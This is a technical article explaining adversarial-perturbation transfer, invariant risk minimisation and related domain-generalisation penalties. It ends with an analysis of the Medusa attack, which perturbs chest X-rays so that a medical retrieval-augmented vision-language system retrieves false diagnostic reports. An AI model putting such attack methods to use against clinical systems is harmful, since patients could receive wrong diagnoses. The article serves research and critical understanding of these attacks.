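# Invariant risk minimisation for transferable adversarial perturbations: method, evidence and limits

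## Why do adversarial perturbations often fail on models they were not made on?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels, and the network mislabels a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Here x is the clean picture, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation, so the network receives x + δ. The attacker must keep δ within a perturbation budget ε, which in most of this literature limits how much any single pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common choice, ε = 16/255, lets each value change by up to 16.

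An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce the wrong label the attacker chose, which is much harder. The attack success rate is the share of test pictures on which the attack succeeds.

The standard ways of computing δ need the model's gradients, and hence its internal parameters, which an outsider usually lacks. An attacker can instead compute δ on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then try it on the target model, whose internals are unknown. (The target model is the model under attack, whether or not the attack is a targeted one.) A perturbation transfers if it works on a model that was not used to compute it.

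Adversarial perturbations made on one model often fail on another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many published attacks on the same 1,000 pictures at ε = 16/255. A basic iterative attack computed on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled that network on 99.6% of the pictures. The same perturbations fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. One proposal for closing such gaps borrows invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for training predictors that work well across different sources of data, but whether that makes sense depends on why the gap exists.

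### The gradient step, and what momentum adds

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small move raises the loss, that is, makes the correct label less likely. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

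If the loss were exactly linear, this would be the best possible move under a cap on each pixel. It is not linear, so the iterative version takes T smaller steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

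Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries puts all steps on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 1, roughly where transfer peaked in their tests, every earlier gradient keeps its full weight.

Dong and colleagues made perturbations with the network Inception-v3 as the surrogate. A single step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of pictures and a different network, ResNet-152, on 25.3%. Ten iterations raised the first figure to 100% but lowered the second to 16.2%. Success on the other networks fell gradually as the number of iterations increased from one to ten. They said the perturbation "overfits" the surrogate, as a predictor does when it is trained for too long. Adding momentum kept success on the surrogate at 100% and raised it on ResNet-152 to 35.6%.

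It is less certain why momentum helps. Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier update directions move the perturbation out of small regions where only the surrogate makes mistakes. They also mention another possible explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger total change within the same per-pixel limit. They found that momentum made successive updates align more closely, but this is consistent with both explanations.

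Success rates are not always calculated the same way. Dong and colleagues tested only on pictures that all their models already classified correctly. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every perturbed picture that the model mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the perturbation. In their benchmark, the success rate against one network trained on adversarial examples is about 40% for the weakest attacks and for most of the stronger ones, which probably reflects the network's ordinary errors more than the attacks. The 7.5% for the vision transformer may therefore also overstate the attack's success.

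### Averaging over several surrogates

If a perturbation picks up the peculiarities of one surrogate, an obvious remedy is to use several surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the ensemble attack for this reason in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They averaged the predicted probabilities of four networks, computed one perturbation against the average and tried it on a fifth. The gain was largest for targeted attacks. Perturbations made on a single surrogate produced the chosen label on another network for at most 4% of their 100 pictures, while those made on four surrogates did so for 11% to 46%, depending on which network they held out. The ensemble perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 steps per pixel value against about 23. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues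 saw no improvement when they enlarged the single-surrogate perturbations.

Dong and colleagues tried two other places to average: the logits, which are a network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities, and the losses. Logits gave the best transfer in every comparison they ran. Averaging the losses has the simplest form, though, and it makes the logic of the whole approach easiest to see. For K surrogates with losses L₁ to L_K, the attacker solves

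$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Compare the ordinary way of training a predictor with parameters θ on n labelled examples, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Apart from the sign and the budget, training a model and attacking the surrogates are the same problem with the roles exchanged. Training varies the model's parameters while the data stay fixed, and the attack varies δ while the models stay fixed, so δ takes the place of the parameters and each surrogate takes the place of a data point. Dong and colleagues also described the attack as, in effect, training an adversarial example with models as the training data. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) defines the empirical risk of an adversarial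 example as its loss over the N surrogates at hand, and its population risk as its loss over the whole class of models it might be used against. The attacker wants a high population risk but can only raise the empirical risk, and any gap between the two leaves room for overfitting.

Perturbations that fool several models at once can still often fail on a model left out of the attack. When Dong and colleagues averaged the losses of three networks and held out ResNet-152, the iterative attack succeeded on 98.2% of pictures against the three networks and 40.1% against ResNet-152. Adding momentum raised success on ResNet-152 to 65.2% and barely changed success on the other three. In the 2026 benchmark, a plain averaging ensemble of four convolutional networks scored between 99.4% and 100% on its own members and 32.2% on the vision transformer. That is still more than double the 14.5% that the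 momentum attack achieved from ResNet-50 alone, so extra surrogates do help, much as extra data would. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which averages over transformed and randomly perturbed copies, reached 90.6% on the same transformer.

Optimising a perturbation on surrogate models resembles ERM, with the surrogates as training examples, but two differences make transfer harder. First, the attacker has far more values to adjust than examples to fit, since a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values and there are only three or four surrogates. Second, the usual case for ERM assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training data, but four convolutional networks are not a random sample from a population that includes transformers. Adding more convolutional networks would reduce the error from having few surrogates, but it would do little about the error from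 having only one kind.

Differences between networks' gradients also make transfer harder. Liu and colleagues computed the angles between the gradients of their five networks on the same picture and found them almost orthogonal. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) also report very low gradient similarity for one sampled picture in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, and argue that an attack that averages over the networks without accounting for these differences will overfit the ensemble. Yet when Liu and colleagues plotted the region in which each network labels one picture correctly, the edges of the regions lined up well. The networks may therefore share weaknesses that are hard to see from their gradients at a single point.

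### Three models and one shared weakness

Averaging can fail even when the models share a weakness. In a small example, three models each compute a score as a weighted sum of three input values, with fixed weights. The attacker wants to lower the score and can change each value by at most 1. Surrogate A has weights (1, 3, −1), surrogate B has (1, −1, 3), and the target, which the attacker cannot see, has (1, −2, −1).

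The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. The average gradient over the two surrogates is (1, 1, 1), so the signed step that lowers the averaged score is (−1, −1, −1). This step changes surrogate A's score by −1 − 3 + 1 = −3, surrogate B's by −1 + 1 − 3 = −3, and the target's by −1 + 2 + 1 = +2. The attack works equally well on both surrogates but moves the target's score in the wrong direction.

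| Step | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1), from the averaged gradient | −3 | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| (−1, −1, +1), best for A alone | −5 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, +1, −1), best for B alone | +3 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, 0, 0), first value only | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, moving only the first value lowers all three scores by 1, because all three models give that value a weight of 1. The surrogates' weights on the second and third values have opposite signs. A has 3 and B has −1 on one of these values, and the reverse on the other. Both pairs average to +1, the same as the first value, where the surrogates' weights match, so the sign function treats all three entries alike.

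The optimisation is working correctly here. For an attacker who cares only about the surrogates, an average change of −3 is better than one of −1. Momentum smooths the gradient over the steps of the attack and does not reduce the disagreement between models. It would make no difference here, since the gradient of a linear score is the same at every step.

The example is more extreme than the measured cases because the weights of A and B point partly in opposite directions (the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.45), whereas real gradients are closer to orthogonal. The shared step can also do worse than the averaged step. Against a target with weights (1, 2, 1), the shared step would still lower the score by only 1, while the averaged step would lower it by 4. An attacker who used surrogate B alone would also, by luck, have done better against the actual target than the shared step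 does.

### How much depends on the surrogate's random weights

That kind of luck matters even when surrogate and target have the same design. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 copies of VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random initial weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 test pictures, Katzir and Elovici computed 100 perturbations on each surrogate. They paired each perturbation from one surrogate with the one made using identical settings on the other, which gave 10,000 pairs to try on the targets.

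Katzir and Elovici then measured how often the two surrogates in a pair had the same outcome. They agreed 82% of the time for targeted transfer, where surrogate and target must give the same wrong label, and 80% of the time for untargeted transfer. Most of this agreement was joint failure. When examples that fooled no target from either surrogate were excluded, agreement fell to 14% for targeted transfer and 27% for untargeted transfer. These figures imply that about 79% of the targeted comparisons and 73% of the untargeted ones were joint failures. When an example did transfer from at least one surrogate, the outcome usually depended on which of the two nominally identical networks the attacker had used.

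Optimising δ on a single surrogate is like using ERM to fit a predictor to one data point. δ picks up chance features of that model's training, just as the predictor would pick up the noise in that point. Averaging over several retrained copies should cancel part of this effect, but Katzir and Elovici did not test ensembles, so we cannot tell from their figures how much.

The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. Their attack follows the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the perturbed image very close to it, whereas an attack that used the full budget could move the image further past the boundary and would probably transfer more consistently. In an earlier experiment with one VGG-19 surrogate and 100 targets, they also found an average untargeted transfer rate of 36%, which is too high to be consistent with the later figures. Either that surrogate happened to transfer unusually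 well, or the two experiments count successes differently.

They also found that sharing an architecture does not ensure that perturbations transfer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations from a small convolutional network fooled other networks of the same architecture 8% of the time on average, but fooled random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees, 74% of the time. The correlation between the two rates across perturbations was only 0.24.

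Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a given perturbation will fool a given target, and that transfer is therefore little threat from attackers who cannot risk failure. Their data support the first claim fairly well for single surrogates. The second claim leaves out attackers who can try again, and it offers little reassurance about a model's robustness. For example, in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), two attacks on detectors of faked images succeeded only 7.21% and 19.52% of the time, averaged over all available surrogates. When an oracle could choose among all the surrogates except the target itself, both attacks came close to saturation, because different surrogates exposed different inputs on which the target was weak.

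Other models could therefore reveal the weaknesses, but that near-saturation is an upper bound that relies on feedback from the target. Similarly, in the three-model example, the step (−1, 0, 0) is easy to recommend when all three lists of weights are visible, but an attacker has only the first two. Can a method find the direction that the models share using only the surrogates?

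## What is invariant risk minimisation?

People who train predictors face a similar difficulty when they have data from a few sources and want a predictor that also works on an unseen source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed looking for what the available sources have in common and ignoring what changes between them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* motivates its method with the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow standing on a sandy beach. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not prevent this, because the background does predict the animal in the training data.

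But suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Cows look the same in both countries, but the link between cows and grass varies, which is a sign that it may not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys this information, so they keep data from different sources separate.

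### One classifier for every environment

An environment e is one source of data, with its own distribution of inputs Xᵉ and labels Yᵉ. The risk of a predictor f in that environment is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

IRM aims for low risk in the worst environment that might occur, using data from only a few environments. It splits the predictor f into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction, so f = w ∘ Φ. In a deep network, w is usually the last layer and Φ is everything before it. Φ is invariant if the same w is the best possible classifier on top of it in every environment.

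Suppose that each of the two countries has as many cows as camels, and that camels appear on sand as often as cows appear on grass. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. If Φ extracts only the background colour, no single w can output both probabilities, so Φ is not invariant. If Φ extracts the animal's shape, the same w is best in both countries.

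The two countries differ only in how likely a green picture is to show a cow. A classifier that outputs only labels would answer "cow" for every green picture in both, so it would look invariant. The definition therefore needs a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy, which most image classifiers use. For cross-entropy and squared error, Φ is invariant exactly when the average label among inputs with the same features is the same in every environment.

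IRM looks for the invariant representation that predicts best:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

This is a two-level problem. The outer level searches for a Φ and a w with a low total loss. The constraint contains an inner search for each environment, which checks that no other classifier w̄ would do better there. The low total loss is needed because a useless representation can also be invariant. For example, if each country has equal numbers of cows and camels, a Φ that ignores the picture makes 0.5 the best guess in both.

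The method also requires each example to be labelled with the environment it came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) discusses a variant that learns how to weight the environments when they are unlabelled.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a number Y to predict. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

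$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \epsilon, \;\; \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta, \;\; \eta \sim N(0, 1)$$

The two training environments differ only in noise level, with σ² = 10 in one and σ² = 20 in the other. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the noise level.

For the regression on both inputs, note that X₂ − X₁ = ε + η. Of the variance of that sum, ε contributes the fraction σ²/(σ² + 1), so the best estimate of ε is that fraction of X₂ − X₁. Adding it to X₁ gives

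$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}\, X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\, X_2$$

| Regression | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on X₁ alone | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| on X₂ alone | X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| on both | X₁ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| on both | X₂ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The coefficient on X₁ stays fixed only when X₁ is the sole input. Once X₂ enters the regression, both coefficients change with the noise.

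The invariant rule Ŷ = X₁ fits the training data much worse than the rule ERM learns from the pooled data, Ŷ = 0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂. The invariant rule's mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the pooled rule's is 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled rule loses this advantage when the environment changes enough. At σ² = 0.1, its error is 0.88 and the invariant rule's is 0.1. If someone fixes X₂ at one million regardless of Y, the pooled rule's predictions are too high by more than 900,000, while the invariant rule is unaffected.

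Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. In this example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952.

### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

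Checking the constraint takes a lot of computation, because each candidate Φ requires finding a new best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore add to the loss a penalty, weighted by λ, for how far w is from optimal in each environment.

The distance between w and the environment's own best classifier is a poor measure to minimise because it can increase as Φ approaches the invariant representation. Suppose Φ outputs the two features X₁ and cX₂, and w gives them weights 1 and 0. Setting c = 0 removes X₂ and gives the invariant representation. When c is tiny but not zero, the best classifier for σ² = 10 compensates by giving the second feature a weight of 0.909/c. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0 and drops to zero only at c = 0, so an optimiser that follows the slope moves away from the solution.

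Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the equations that a least-squares optimum must satisfy:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\, Y^e] \big\rVert^2$$

In the example this equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c does. It is proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to w.

There is still a loophole. Shrinking Φ by some factor and enlarging w by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty as small as one likes. Fixing w closes it. Fixing w costs no generality in principle, because Φ can absorb any change that w would have made. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can even be the single number 1, a dummy classifier that multiplies the output of Φ and changes nothing. Φ is then the whole predictor, and the result is IRMv1:

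$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The gradient in the penalty measures how fast the loss in environment e changes when all the predictor's outputs are scaled up slightly. The penalty is zero if no small rescaling would lower the loss in any environment.

For the pooled rule in the example, this derivative is +0.59 at σ² = 10 and −0.59 at σ² = 20. Slightly smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The derivatives cancel in the summed loss, which is why ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel, and the penalty is 0.69.

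Which linear rules escape the penalty? For a rule aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is zero when

$$\sigma^2\,(a + 2b - a^2 - 2ab - 2b^2) = b^2$$

The right side does not depend on σ², so the equation can hold for both noise levels only if b = 0, and then a = a². The only rules left are Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0, and the first has the lower loss, so two environments are enough here to identify the cause.

### What the simplification loses

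IRMv1 reaches that rule only as λ approaches infinity. A small weight b on X₂ lowers the squared error in proportion to b, while the penalty grows only in proportion to b⁴ if a adjusts to match. Even at λ = 100,000, the best rule gives X₂ a weight of about 0.055. Arjovsky and colleagues' demonstration code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

The penalty is also weaker than the original constraint, which required that no other classifier do better. A zero derivative at w = 1 shows only that no multiple of the current output would do better. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 has zero penalty in every environment, even where the average label is far from 0 and a different constant would do better. The ordinary loss term usually excludes that predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other non-invariant predictors can satisfy both terms.

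Because IRM tests one number per environment, each environment also supplies only one equation. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent features), the original paper's guarantee for linear predictors requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. For 20 inputs of which 10 are causes, that means more than 12. In the paper's tests of such a case on artificial data, with only three environments, IRM still recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants. These examples therefore needed fewer environments than the guarantee requires, but their data followed the linear structure that the theory assumes. The paper gives no guarantee for nonlinear representations. The penalty is also non-convex, so the solution can depend on where the optimiser starts.

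Invariance over the training environments does not guarantee good predictions in other environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse.

### Coloured MNIST

The experiment that made IRM known uses handwritten digits from MNIST, recoloured so that colour is a misleading cue, like the grass. The network must classify each digit as below 5 or not. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a network that recognised every digit perfectly would score 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but gave it the wrong colour in 20% of cases in the first training environment and 10% in the second. In the test environment, 90% of the digits had the wrong colour.

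Predicting from colour alone is therefore correct 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. Predicting from shape alone is correct 75% of the time in both. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while one trained with IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey digits, which could not rely on colour, scored 73.0% in the test.

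These results show that the penalty can make a network stop using a feature that predicts well in training. They are weaker evidence that someone without access to the test environment could have achieved the same. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reused the set-up, in which the penalty's weight jumps from 1 to about 91,000 at step 190, values chosen by grid search. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) notes that some scores in its table for this task came from tuning on the test set. It also reports scores of 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM on the DomainBed benchmark's version of the task, with settings chosen on data from the training environments.

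### Other quantities to make equal

Several later methods keep the environments and the weighted penalty but replace the condition on the classifier. V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced, makes the losses equal:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big)$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the whole network and β for the weight of the penalty. On Coloured MNIST this discourages the use of colour, because colour predicts better in one training environment than in the other. In the example with one cause and one effect it would do harm. The invariant rule has losses of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25, while the pooled rule has almost equal losses and a variance below 0.001. Its inventors acknowledge that V-REx performs poorly when some environments are inherently noisier than others,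 and that IRM does well there.

V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. The same paper tried 340 settings at each level of imbalance on versions of Coloured MNIST that also varied the mix of classes, digits or shades. At strong imbalance, no IRM setting beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4% of trials when the mix of classes varied, 23.7% when the mix of digits varied and 2.0% when the mix of shades varied.

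Four other methods compare gradients. Each training example i in environment e has a gradient of its loss with respect to the network's parameters, and gₑ is the average of these gradients over the environment.

- Inter Gradient Alignment (IGA) penalises the variance of the average gradients across environments. For two environments A and B this comes down to ‖g_A − g_B‖². It is the plainest example of a gradient-variance penalty.
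- Fish, from *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), rewards a large inner product g_A · g_B. The inner product grows when the gradients point the same way, but also when they simply become longer.
- Fishr, from Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, computes how much the gradients of single examples vary within each environment, parameter by parameter, and makes these variances equal across environments.
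- The AND-mask adds no penalty. It changes the update instead, and *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it as setting to zero any component of a gradient whose sign most of the other environments do not share.

IGA and Fishr are easy to confuse because both involve a variance of gradients. An example with one parameter and two environments, A and B, each containing two examples, shows the difference. If the gradients are 1 and 3 in A and −3 and −1 in B, the averages are 2 and −2 but the spread is the same, so IGA gives a penalty and Fishr does not. If the gradients in B are instead −2 and 6, both averages are 2 but the spread is much larger in B, so only Fishr gives a penalty.

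| Method | Opposite averages, same spread | Same average, different spread |
|---|---|---|
| IGA penalty | 16 | 0 |
| Fish reward | −4 | +4 |
| Fishr penalty | 0 | 225 |
| AND-mask | no update | normal update |

IGA would penalise only the first case, and Fishr only the second. The table omits V-REx because its penalty depends on the losses, which these gradients do not determine.

Ramé and colleagues ran several of the methods on Coloured MNIST with the settings chosen for IRM, averaging over ten runs:

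| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr, all parameters | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr, representation only | 65.6% | 73.8% |

All the penalties discourage the use of colour. The last row, which has the highest test accuracy, comes from a version of Fishr that places no direct condition on the classifier. IRM's condition, that the classifier be optimal everywhere, is evidently not the only one that works on Coloured MNIST, so results on this dataset provide little evidence about which kind of agreement should be enforced.

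### How the methods are connected

Hemati and colleagues explain the similar results by working out the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss for the last layer of a network. Let z_q be feature q of an input, ŷ_p the predicted probability of class p, and y_p equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivatives with respect to the bias b_p (the constant that the layer adds to the score of class p) and the weight w_pq are

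$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_p} = \hat y_p - y_p, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{pq}} = (\hat y_p - y_p)\, z_q$$

In the final linear layer, the gradient for a bias is the prediction error, and the gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by a feature. Applied to this layer, IGA and Fish push the averages of both quantities to be the same across environments. Fishr works with their squares. Ramé and colleagues show that, for the biases, the Fishr penalty compares the environments' mean squared errors. This is the V-REx penalty with squared error in place of cross-entropy, so Fishr, which matches gradients, overlaps with V-REx, which matches losses.

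Matching first derivatives has a limit, however. Near the end of training the average gradients approach zero in every environment, and there is little left to match. Hemati and colleagues therefore also compare second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian and describe how sharply the loss curves. Suppose a training environment S and an unseen environment T share the same best classifier θ*. Both gradients are zero there, so a second-order expansion leaves only the curvature. For any classifier within a small distance r of θ*, the rise in loss above the minimum differs between the two environments by at most about

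$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2\, \lVert H_T - H_S \rVert$$

where H_S and H_T are the two Hessians. If the curvatures match, a classifier that is nearly optimal on S is nearly optimal on T as well. On one held-out set of sketches, their method scored 77.0% when it matched gradients only, 79.4% with Hessians only and 81.4% with both. This agrees with the theory, though it is a single comparison, and the theory takes for granted that a shared best classifier exists.

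Hemati and colleagues' comparison of what each method aligns leaves out IRM, but Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, relate it to the others. They write its penalty with the gradient of the whole classifier θ in place of the single dummy number. For K environments with losses L₁ to L_K, the IRM penalty and the gradient-variance penalty are then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \nabla_\theta L_k \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \nabla_\theta L_k - \overline{\nabla_\theta L} \rVert^2$$

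where the bar marks the average over environments. The IRM penalty is zero only if every gradient is zero. The gradient-variance penalty is also zero when the gradients are equal and large.

The IRM penalty and the gradient-variance penalty are equal at a minimum of the average loss, because the average gradient there is zero. Elsewhere they can differ widely. For example, if two environments both have a gradient of 2, the IRM penalty is 4 and the gradient-variance penalty is 0.

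## How is the idea turned into an attack penalty, and what does that penalty measure?

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied IRM to adversarial perturbations by treating each surrogate model as an environment. It attacks medical systems that answer questions about a picture, such as a chest X-ray. In these systems, a retriever searches a database for written reports that seem to match the picture, then a language model that can also read images uses those reports to write an answer. The attacker changes only the picture. If the perturbation makes the retriever return reports of pneumonia for a healthy chest, the answer will tend to follow them.

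The retriever is an image-text model similar to CLIP, a widely used general-purpose model. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its own text. Closeness means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. The attacker does not know which model the target system uses, so Shang and colleagues compute δ on other image-text models, chosen from CLIP and three medical models.

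### From environments to surrogates

| | IRM | Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the environment | the surrogate model |
| What the optimiser adjusts | the representation Φ | the perturbation δ |
| What should be small | the risk in each environment | the attack loss on each surrogate |
| What all sources have in common | one classifier w | no counterpart |
| Where the result should hold | an unseen environment | the target model |

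Most of this table extends a comparison between attacking and training that Dong and colleagues drew earlier. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) generalises it by treating an attack as minimising risk over a distribution of models, where the risk on target models equals the risk on surrogates plus a gap. Averaging over surrogates lowers the surrogate risk, while a penalty borrowed from IRM is intended to reduce the gap.

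The translation is looser in two places. In IRM, an environment's risk is an average over many examples, whereas a surrogate contributes one loss for the one image under attack. A method such as Fishr, which compares how much gradients vary within each environment, therefore can't be applied here, because each surrogate gives only one gradient. The attack also has no counterpart to IRM's classifier, which matters more because IRM defines invariance through that classifier.

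### A loss that favours false reports

For one surrogate, let s₀ be the cosine similarity between the perturbed picture and its true report, and let s₁ to s_m be its similarities to m false reports that the attacker has chosen. Shang and colleagues' attack loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{m} e^{s_r/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + \sum_{r=1}^{m} e^{s_r/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the softmax share of the false reports. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares. The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares respond to differences in similarity, and Shang and colleagues set it to 0.07. The loss is low when the combined share of the false reports is close to 1, so the attacker minimises the loss here, whereas the attacks on classifiers maximised it.

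This is a version of the contrastive loss used to train image-text models, with the roles of true and false reports swapped. Minimising it moves the picture's embedding towards the false reports and away from the true one. The false reports enter the loss as a sum, so the embedding needs to be close to only one of them.

The loss compares the false reports with only one correct report, the picture's own. The retriever's database also contains reports on other healthy patients, and any of these could rank above the false ones. A low loss on a surrogate therefore does not guarantee that the search would return false reports, even if the target system used that surrogate as its retriever.

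### The penalty and the held-out surrogates

With K surrogates, let v_k be the perturbed picture's embedding in surrogate k and L_k the attack loss there. The gradient of L_k with respect to v_k, written g_k, gives the direction in which a small move of the embedding would raise the loss fastest. Shang and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert g_k - \bar g \rVert^2, \qquad g_k = \nabla_{v_k} L_k$$

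subject to the perturbation budget, where ḡ is the average of the g_k and λ = 0.1. The first term is an ordinary ensemble attack. The second is the variance of the gradients across surrogates, which Shang and colleagues call the IRM penalty.

Their reason for adding it is that "truly robust perturbations should induce consistent failure behaviors" across different surrogates. This is a sensible way to read IRM. In the cows and camels example, the link between cows and grass was suspect because it varied between countries. A weakness that only one surrogate has would likewise vary between surrogates. The embedding is a natural place to look for such differences because retrieval depends on it directly.

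Shang and colleagues divide the surrogates into a training set and a held-out set. The published algorithm takes five steps on the training set with the penalised loss, then 100 steps on the held-out set with the plain attack loss. These two phases run one after the other, although their names, the inner and outer loops, suggest that the five steps are repeated within each outer step. The penalty is therefore active in only 5 of 105 steps. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 1/255, so the later steps could easily undo the changes made in the first five.

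The penalty could still affect the later steps through momentum. The algorithm carries the running sum of gradients from the first phase into the second, with a momentum factor of 1. Unlike Dong and colleagues' version, it does not put the gradients on a common scale before adding them. Large gradients from the first five steps could therefore dominate the sum for some time, particularly if the later gradients are small.

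Shang and colleagues describe the second phase as simulating an attack on an unknown model. It begins that way, but each step then fits δ to the held-out surrogates. By the end, every surrogate has helped determine δ, so the attacker has none left for checking whether δ transfers.

### Why this is not IRMv1

IRMv1 gives every environment the same dummy classifier and penalises the squared gradient with respect to it. Medusa has no shared classifier because each surrogate evaluates the image with its own text embeddings. No single classifier could therefore be optimal for all the surrogates, so IRM's definition of invariance does not apply. Medusa uses a gradient-variance penalty, which is zero whenever the gradients are equal, even if they are large.

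The penalty requires the gradients to be equal rather than zero, which is partly an advantage for an attack. The perturbation budget usually stops δ at a point where a larger change would still lower the loss. The gradients there are not zero, so requiring them to be zero would conflict with the budget, but they can still be equal.

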